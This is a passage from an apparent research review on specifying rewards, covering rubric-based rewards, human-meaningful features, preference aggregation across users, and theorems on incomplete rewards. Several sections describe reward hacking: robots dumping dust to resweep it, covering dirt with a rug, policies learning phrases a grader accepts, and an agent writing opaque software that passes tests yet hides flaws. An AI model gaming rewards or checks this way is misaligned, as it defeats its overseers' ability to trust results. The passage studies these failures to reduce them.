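| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs, half discarded | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 |

ArmoRM's lead on RewardBench did not carry over to the other benchmarks. DeepSeek-GRM's results are more even than the single-score model's, but the single-score model was better at recognising correct answers, even when DeepSeek-GRM was run 32 times. Without the principle-writing step, DeepSeek-GRM's average for a single run fell from 69.9 to 67.5. Liu and colleagues leave training a policy with DeepSeek-GRM to future work.

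Rubrics move the writing to an earlier stage. In the method of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a strong language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each training question, based on a reference answer, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then checks the policy's answers. If c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight, the reward is

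r = Σ w·c / Σ w.

The cheaper model can instead receive the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. Gunjal and colleagues used this version to train Qwen2.5 7B on about 3,500 medical prompts from the HealthBench benchmark, then tested the trained model on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
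| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question. In a separate experiment, training with rubrics on open-ended science questions improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, by up to 7% relative to training with ratings made without a rubric. Some of what the policy learned therefore carried over to a different format.

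Rubrics can also catch errors in reasoning that programs miss when they check only the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise bogus steps in a mathematical argument even when the result is correct. It also reports an experiment in which a mixture of program checks and rubrics worked better than either alone. Researchers have begun to use rubrics for tasks with images too, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026).

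### What people leave unsaid

People's instructions are often incomplete. Hwang and colleagues tested instructions that lacked an object ("Stay close") or a relation ("Table"). With clear instructions, GPT-4o's masks included every relevant number, and 79% of the numbers included were relevant. With incomplete instructions, the masks left out 9% of the relevant numbers, and only 53% of the numbers included were relevant.

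The remedy is to have GPT-5 compare the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the person said "Stay away" and the arm went around the laptop, the person probably meant the laptop. GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76% of the time, and 71% of the numbers in the resulting masks were relevant. But the masks left out 12% of the relevant numbers, slightly more than before.

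All these instructions concerned a single criterion. A person who says "Stay away from the laptop" also wants the coffee to stay in the mug, but probably wouldn't think to mention it. GPT-4o could reasonably mark the mug's rotation as irrelevant to the instruction. The penalty would then train the reward to ignore tilt, even if the mug was level in every demonstration. Using language this way can therefore remove from the reward a preference that the demonstrations showed.

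One reply is to look for behaviour that the named features don't explain, as Bobu and colleagues did with physical corrections. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, a method that alternates between using a language model to propose features that might explain the demonstrations and using inverse reinforcement learning to find their weights. ALGAE can detect when a feature is missing and define a new one without asking anyone, but it can find the level-mug feature only if the demonstrations differ from what the robot would have done anyway.

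Rubrics have the same problem with minor criteria. When Gunjal and colleagues kept only the essential criteria, the HealthBench score fell from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, possibly because it is hard for a language model to predict which mistakes the policy will make.

### Names that don't match what the model measures

A score labelled "helpfulness" may measure something else. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's attribute scores correlated strongly with its verbosity score. They corrected this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, choosing the multiple so that the correlation disappeared on a reference dataset.

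Suppose a long answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 5 for verbosity, and a short one scores 3 and 2. Subtracting half the verbosity score from the helpfulness score leaves 1.5 for the long answer and 2 for the short one, so the order reverses. That is right if the long answer was only padded, but the correction would wrongly make the same change if it contained a necessary warning. The correction also guarantees zero correlation between the corrected score and verbosity only on the reference dataset, and a policy in training will soon write answers unlike the ones in that dataset.

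The names let people see that length is influencing helpfulness, which a single score would not show. But the names can give false confidence. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) tests policies trained on mixtures of ArmoRM's attributes by scoring them on five attributes, three of them new. ArmoRM also supplies the test scores, so a policy that exploits a flaw in ArmoRM's measure of honesty would appear more honest. CROME's artificial pairs are a better check, provided the rewriting changes only one attribute.

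Written reasons can mislead in a similar way. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier type of model that writes a critique and then produces a number from a separate output. Over repeated runs the critique changed a lot but the number hardly did, so the number can't have depended much on the critique's details. They also gave DeepSeek-GRM's base model the correct verdict in advance for some training examples, and it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

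### Whose criteria are they?

GPT-4's list of things "from a typical kitchen" may not fit the user's kitchen, so Peng and colleagues let people edit it. They recommend this when the stakes are high or tastes differ.

A model's own criteria may also add little to its judgement. On hard chat questions, GPT-4o chose the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to the right verdict, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. The weaker Gemma 2 27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the selected ones. The gains from selection overstate what good principles would achieve on new questions, because the selection used the correct verdicts on the test questions.

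Outside information helps a language model write rubrics. Those it wrote from reference answers did about as well as those written by people, and clearly better than those it wrote without references. The choice of model matters less. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma 3 27B, the RewardBench score of one version of CROME fell from 87.8 to 85.2, still above RRM's 82.5. But both benchmarks mostly measure qualities that people broadly agree on, such as accuracy and safety, and a language model is more likely to guess those than the habits of one user.

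### Satisfying the wording alone

A policy trained on written criteria only needs the judge to accept that it has met them. One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The formula gives a total dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the answer should recommend about 150 units in the first four hours. With the weights used for training, the seven criteria are worth 5.3 points in total. An answer that dangerously recommends all 780 units at once could still earn 2.0 points, or 38% of the full reward, by meeting the criteria on the formula, the patient's data and the severity of the condition. A stock warning could also satisfy the criterion on mentioning the risks of correcting too fast.

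The HealthBench results can't rule out such behaviour, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in training and graded the final answers. A policy that had learned which phrases GPT-4o-mini accepts would do well in both. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence, since a multiple-choice answer is right or wrong however the policy words it. Similarly, doctors could grade the medical answers at several points in training to check whether their grades keep rising with the rubric score.

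Wording still affects CROME's scores, even though this reward model was trained to ignore it. Srivastava and colleagues tested CROME on reWordBench, which paraphrases text or adds irrelevant material without changing which answer is better. CROME outperformed the alternatives tested on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, but its accuracy was about 20% lower than on the original questions, compared with a drop of about 22% for RRM. A policy in training can change its wording in far more ways than these 23.

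## How far do human-meaningful features reduce specification errors?

Feature traces, similarity judgements and rubrics all try to build the reward on features that people recognise. The aim is to avoid specification errors, in which the agent's reward differs from what people want by enough to change the best behaviour. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Some specification errors arise because the representation lacks a feature that matters or contains one that doesn't.
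2. People can supply the features they use, by naming them, demonstrating them or answering questions.
3. Some reward function of those features expresses what people want.
4. That function takes less data to learn correctly once the features are in place.

Bobu and colleagues cautiously make much the same case, saying that an aligned representation "may" ensure that the robot captures everything the person's objective depends on. But even if all four premises are true, they only show that one source of error shrinks. Wrong weights, faulty measurements and mistaken judgements can still cause bad behaviour.

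### The robot that dumps its dust

The standard example of a missing feature is a sweeping robot that earns reward for collecting dust. If a room contains 10 units of dust, the robot earns 10 by sweeping once. It can then dump the dust and sweep again for another 10, and repeat this forever. Bobu and colleagues attribute this exploit to the representation, which contains only the dust collected and lacks features such as not adding dust to the floor.

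Changing the weight on dust collected doesn't help, because a positive weight rewards the robot for dumping dust and sweeping it up again, and a negative one rewards it for leaving the dust alone. Human feedback doesn't help either. If a person prefers a robot that sweeps once to one that sweeps, dumps and sweeps again, a learner with this single feature treats that choice as a preference for 10 units of dust over 20, so it gives dust collection a negative weight.

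Now add a feature for dust dumped on the floor:

r = dust collected − v × dust dumped.

Sweeping once earns 10, and sweeping, dumping and sweeping again earns 20 − 10v. The same answer from the person now correctly implies that v is above 1. This supports the claims that missing features cause errors and that the right features make the reward easier to learn. Irrelevant features can also cause errors, as the spinning arm did in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

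The new feature alone doesn't solve the problem. If v is 0.5, each extra cycle still earns 5, and the robot behaves as badly as before.

### Right features, wrong reward

How accurate the weights must be depends on the choices the agent faces. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a robot receives a set reward for each room it cleans: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks one set of rooms above another when the true reward ranks them the other way round. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. This proxy is not hackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. But if the kitchen were worth 3, cleaning it alone would be better than cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, but the proxy would rank it lower.

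Leaving out a feature can also be harmful or harmless, depending on what each feature is worth. If each room is worth 1 and the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth 2 together. If the attic were worth 3 and the others 1 each, the proxy would never reverse a ranking, though it wouldn't reward the robot for cleaning the other two rooms.

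A reward can also use the right feature but measure it badly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells with no visible dirt, while the true reward counts loads delivered to the bin. Covering a cell takes one action, but vacuuming a second cell requires a trip to the bin first, so an agent that maximises the sensor's count has no reason to visit the bin. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives older examples, such as a robot that closes its eyes so that it sees no mess, and one that pours bleach down the drain because it is rewarded for using bleach, which usually accompanies cleaning.

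A learned feature can measure its concept inaccurately, even if it has a human name. A network that learns "closeness to the laptop" from traces can be wrong in places the traces never reached. When users had to teach every feature, noise in the features they taught was enough to remove the method's advantage.

A person who looks in from the doorway might also mistake the rug-covered floor for a clean one. Their comparisons would then favour covering the dirt, and more such comparisons would make the reward model more confident in the mistake. Separate features help a little, because someone can ask specifically whether there is dirt under the rug, but only if somebody suspects it first.

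### What happens when one attribute is still missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that optimising a robot's reward can have arbitrarily bad results, even if people have taught the robot most of the features they care about. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's reward depends on only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps increasing that reward.

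If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its reward ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of these attributes were any higher, the robot could give up a little more of it in exchange for something the reward includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16, and the system's reward counts only revenue and engagement. If the system reduces diversity and well-being equally, utility first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are 5. But the system can still increase its reward by giving up more diversity and well-being, so it ends with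 revenue and engagement at about 7.1, the other two at 0 and a utility of 14.1.

| Attributes in the reward | Utility at the end, if no attribute can fall below zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 |

Here each additional feature improves the result, because a neglected attribute can fall only to zero. The main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It says that for any level of utility, however low, optimising the incomplete reward eventually takes the person below that level. The theorem has two conditions:

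- Among the states that are physically possible, those with at least a given utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one attribute missing from the reward can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, a reward with three of the four attributes gives no more protection in the limit than a reward with one. The first condition holds, for example, if the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows and some technical assumptions are met. It fails if the person would trade one attribute for another at a constant rate forever. For example, if utility is the sum of two attributes and that sum can't exceed 10, moving everything from one to the other leaves the person as well off as before.

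The first condition is plausible because few people would accept unlimited losses of well-being in return for revenue. The second depends on the task, because there is a limit to how dirty a neglected carpet can get, but a neglected effect on someone's health can be fatal. The theorem describes where optimisation ends, but a weak agent may stop before then, while utility is still rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up help. First, the robot must keep every attribute outside its reward constant, so any gain in its reward is a real gain. They admit this is hard, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. Second, people update the reward as the world changes, so that it counts whichever attributes currently bring the most utility per unit of resources. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement, which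 bring seven times as much as diversity and well-being. Once all four are equal, the guarantee ends and the designer should switch the system off.

An incomplete set of features can therefore be good enough for a while. But this second guarantee assumes the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. It also assumes people know about every attribute, including those outside the reward.

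### Features that nobody mentions

People often don't know about every attribute in advance, because some have never come up. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a pot of gold, preferably along dirt paths. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and the robot drives into it. Asking Alice which dirt paths she prefers, or which are most alike, wouldn't have revealed the problem.

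The paper proposes treating Alice's reward as evidence about what she wanted in the places she had in mind. Where there is no lava, a reward that ignores lava and one that strongly penalises it produce the same behaviour. The robot should therefore consider both possible and can then go around the lava to be safe. Alice doesn't have to supply a lava feature beforehand, but the robot's sensors must at least be able to tell lava from dirt and grass.

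*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designers routinely can't specify a perfect reward, for reasons familiar from contract law. Contracts rarely cover every eventuality because writing one that did would be impossible or too expensive. The parties may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a third party to fill the gaps. If rewards are similar, being able to add features later is more useful than starting with a long list. The robot arm that stops and prompts for a feature trace when its current features don't account for a push is designed this way.

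### When no single reward fits everyone

A reward on one consistent person's features can express what they want, almost by definition. If the features determine the person's judgement, some function of them reproduces it, though it may not be a weighted sum. When several people are involved, a reward on their features may not be able to express what they want.

In Dong and colleagues' cycle of three answers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent, as when a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B.

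The excess loss consists of the embedding loss, which comes from answers that the representation merges, and the agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score can reconcile.

In the example, the answers have two yes-or-no features. A has only one of them, B has only the other, and C has both. Suppose the representation contains only the feature that A and C share. It can't distinguish A from C, and since two thirds of people prefer A to B but only one third prefer C to B, the preferences average out to an even split. The model predicts 1/2 where the truth is 2/3, and the excess loss per comparison is

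2/3 × log((2/3) / (1/2)) + 1/3 × log((1/3) / (1/2)) ≈ 0.057.

All of this is embedding loss. With both features, the representation separates the three answers, so the embedding loss disappears. But the best single reward for a symmetrical cycle gives all three the same score, so the model still predicts 1/2 everywhere and the excess loss is still 0.057.

For comparison, suppose people's preferences form no cycle and 80% prefer A to C, as the Bradley–Terry model implies if two thirds prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C.

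| Pooled preferences | Features in the representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | One | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Cycle | Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| No cycle | One | 0.102 | 0 | 0.102 |
| No cycle | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The missing feature caused all of the error in the case without a cycle. When there is a cycle, adding that feature changes the reason for the error but not its size. Better features therefore reduce only the part of the loss that doesn't come from disagreement.

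Dong and colleagues measured embedding loss and agreement cost on three real datasets: Jester, in which people rate jokes; Sushi, in which they rank kinds of sushi; and MT-Bench, in which they judge chatbot conversations. On all three, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions on Jester and Sushi, but the researchers say only that this may be the case on MT-Bench.

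The researchers fitted the scores by gradient descent, and the total may have risen at larger sizes because the fit stopped too early. They also tested whether training the representation and the reward together finds a good balance. The total loss increased over ten rounds on artificial data, in which high-scoring answers became more common after each round.

Dong and colleagues' theorem is about how well a score fits pooled preferences, not how much harm it does. In the cycle, the best reward gives the same score to three answers, each the favourite of a third of the people, so the policy does little damage whichever it gives. But the reward that favoured a tipped mug fitted its data almost perfectly and led to the worst possible behaviour.

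Pooled preferences can also be consistent and still bad for a minority. Suppose nine in ten users want a robot arm to take the shortest path, and the tenth wants it to keep hot coffee away from a sleeping cat. A single score fits the pooled preferences without contradiction, but an arm that follows it carries the coffee over the cat.

### A separate reward for each group

Giving each of the three groups in the cycle its own reward, instead of pooling everyone, would eliminate the agreement cost. Each person could even have their own reward, but individuals give few labels, and someone has to check every resulting policy. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* points out that medical exoskeletons in the United States need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be a heavy burden if every user had a different policy.

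The paper's method, preference-based reward clustering (PREC), learns a small number of rewards on a shared representation:

1. The shared encoder learns, without labels, to predict how the robot's state will change in the next step. The method then freezes it.
2. Each user labels short segments of behaviour as good or bad.
3. The method assigns each user to whichever of K reward models best explains that user's labels.
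4. Each reward model trains on the labels of its own users at full weight and on everyone else's at 5%. The small weight stops a model with few users from overfitting.
5. The method repeats the last two steps eight times, then trains one policy for each reward model.

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking or running robots, with 30 scripted users for each. A user's score for a segment was a weighted sum of three features, such as stability, direction and speed, and the user called the segment good if the score was above 0.5. Users differed only in their weights. Each user labelled 50 or 100 segments, depending on the robot.

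One comparison tests whether the right features make a reward easy to learn. The researchers grouped users by several methods, with 50 labels per user. They used the silhouette score, on which 1 means perfectly separated groups, to measure how well the groups matched the users' true weights. One method received the three true features and estimated each user's weights separately by logistic regression. With two groups, it scored 0.62, about the same as the 0.64 scored by PREC, which did not have the true features. With five groups, it scored only 0.27, while PREC scored 0.54.

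Even with exactly the right features, 50 labels per person didn't give weights accurate enough to sort people into five groups. PREC did better by pooling labels from similar people. The comparison only measures grouping, so it doesn't show how good a policy each separately estimated reward would have produced.

When the labels were accurate, PREC with three or five groups served users better than all the alternatives, both on average and among the worst-off 30%. The alternatives included a single reward for everyone and a separate reward for each user. The pattern largely held when noise changed 16% or 28% of the labels. The table gives users' average scores for the policies they received, including when an ordinary network replaced the shared encoder. Each figure is averaged over two, three and five groups.

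| Robot | All users, shared encoder | All users, ordinary network | Worst-off 30%, shared encoder | Worst-off 30%, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.574 | 0.545 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.417 | 0.165 | 0.141 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.643 | 0.585 | 0.510 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.512 | 0.481 | 0.425 |

PREC's advantage depends on how many labels each user gives. In a further test with Hopper, PREC did much better than both extremes when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. With 500 labels each, learning a separate reward for each user gave the highest average.

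### What grouping costs minorities and new users

In the Ant task, the worst-off 30% of users (nine people) averaged 0.165, about a third of the overall average, and one of them could have scored much lower. In the Hopper test, a single reward for everyone was best or nearly best for the worst-off group when labels were scarce, but it fell behind once users gave more than about 100 labels each.

The company that deploys the robots chooses the number of groups, so a user with unusual preferences may have to join a group that wants something else and be outvoted. Even if this user has a group of their own, other users' labels can outweigh theirs in the reward meant to serve only them. With 30 users who give equally many labels, the other 29 each count 5% as much as this user, which adds up to 1.45 times the user's own weight.

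These experiments didn't add any new users after training. In principle, adding one takes little work, since the method only has to check which existing reward best explains a few of the user's labels. But the method always picks a reward, even if none fits. A confidence estimate like the one that detects missing features from a person's pushes could reveal a poor fit, though it wouldn't provide a better reward.

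The encoder may lack features that some users care about. All 30 scripted users judged behaviour by the same three features, which the researchers had written, so the experiments tested differences in how people weight features but not in which features they notice. The encoder keeps whatever helps to predict the robot's next movement, which probably includes speed and posture but needn't include motor noise, even if one user can't stand it. Training the encoder on people's similarity judgements would address this only if the respondents include someone who minds the noise. Most participants in the FERL and SIRL studies had a technical background.

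### When people cannot judge what an agent does

All these methods assume that people can recognise good behaviour, which may not hold for agents much more capable than their users. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, point out that such agents are promising because they could do things that people don't know how to do. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer could still reward an agent for curing it, but the reward would have to depend on outcomes, because nobody could say which actions are right.

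They argue that if an agent is capable enough, maximising a fixed reward of this kind tends to end in catastrophe, meaning an outcome much worse than random behaviour would produce. Random behaviour is mostly useless but harmless; for example, a robot with an untrained network falls over. A very capable agent with a slightly wrong reward can rearrange the world to maximise that reward. Under the conditions of their proofs, avoiding catastrophe requires a reward that contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

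Good features don't remove that requirement. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, and an answer to a similarity question with three options conveys at most about 1.6 bits, so the 1,000 similarity answers in SIRL's user study conveyed at most about 1,600 bits. Better features make each answer more useful but can't raise this limit. Information about people that a pretrained model has already learned would presumably also count towards the total.

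Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a reward based on outages and simulation tests. Engineers understand both features. But if the agent rewrites the software so that no engineer can follow it, the new version could pass every test and still have a weakness that appears only in an unusual storm.

People don't have to understand a method to judge its effects. A patient can tell that the pain has stopped without knowing how the drug works. Separate features also let different people and instruments check different effects, which a single overall verdict doesn't allow. If a plan leads to situations unlike any in which people taught the features, the agent can treat its scores as unreliable and ask before it acts, as the robot should when it meets lava. Human features then determine where the agent may act alone,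 and nobody has to rely on them to score everything it could do. This fits Marklund and colleagues' finding that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

The reply is convincing for effects that appear soon and that someone knows how to measure. But an agent that stays within familiar territory will pass up some good plans because they are strange. Staying there also offers little protection against slow harm from ordinary-looking actions. If the new grid software wore out the transformers over ten years, every feature would look normal until the transformers began to fail.
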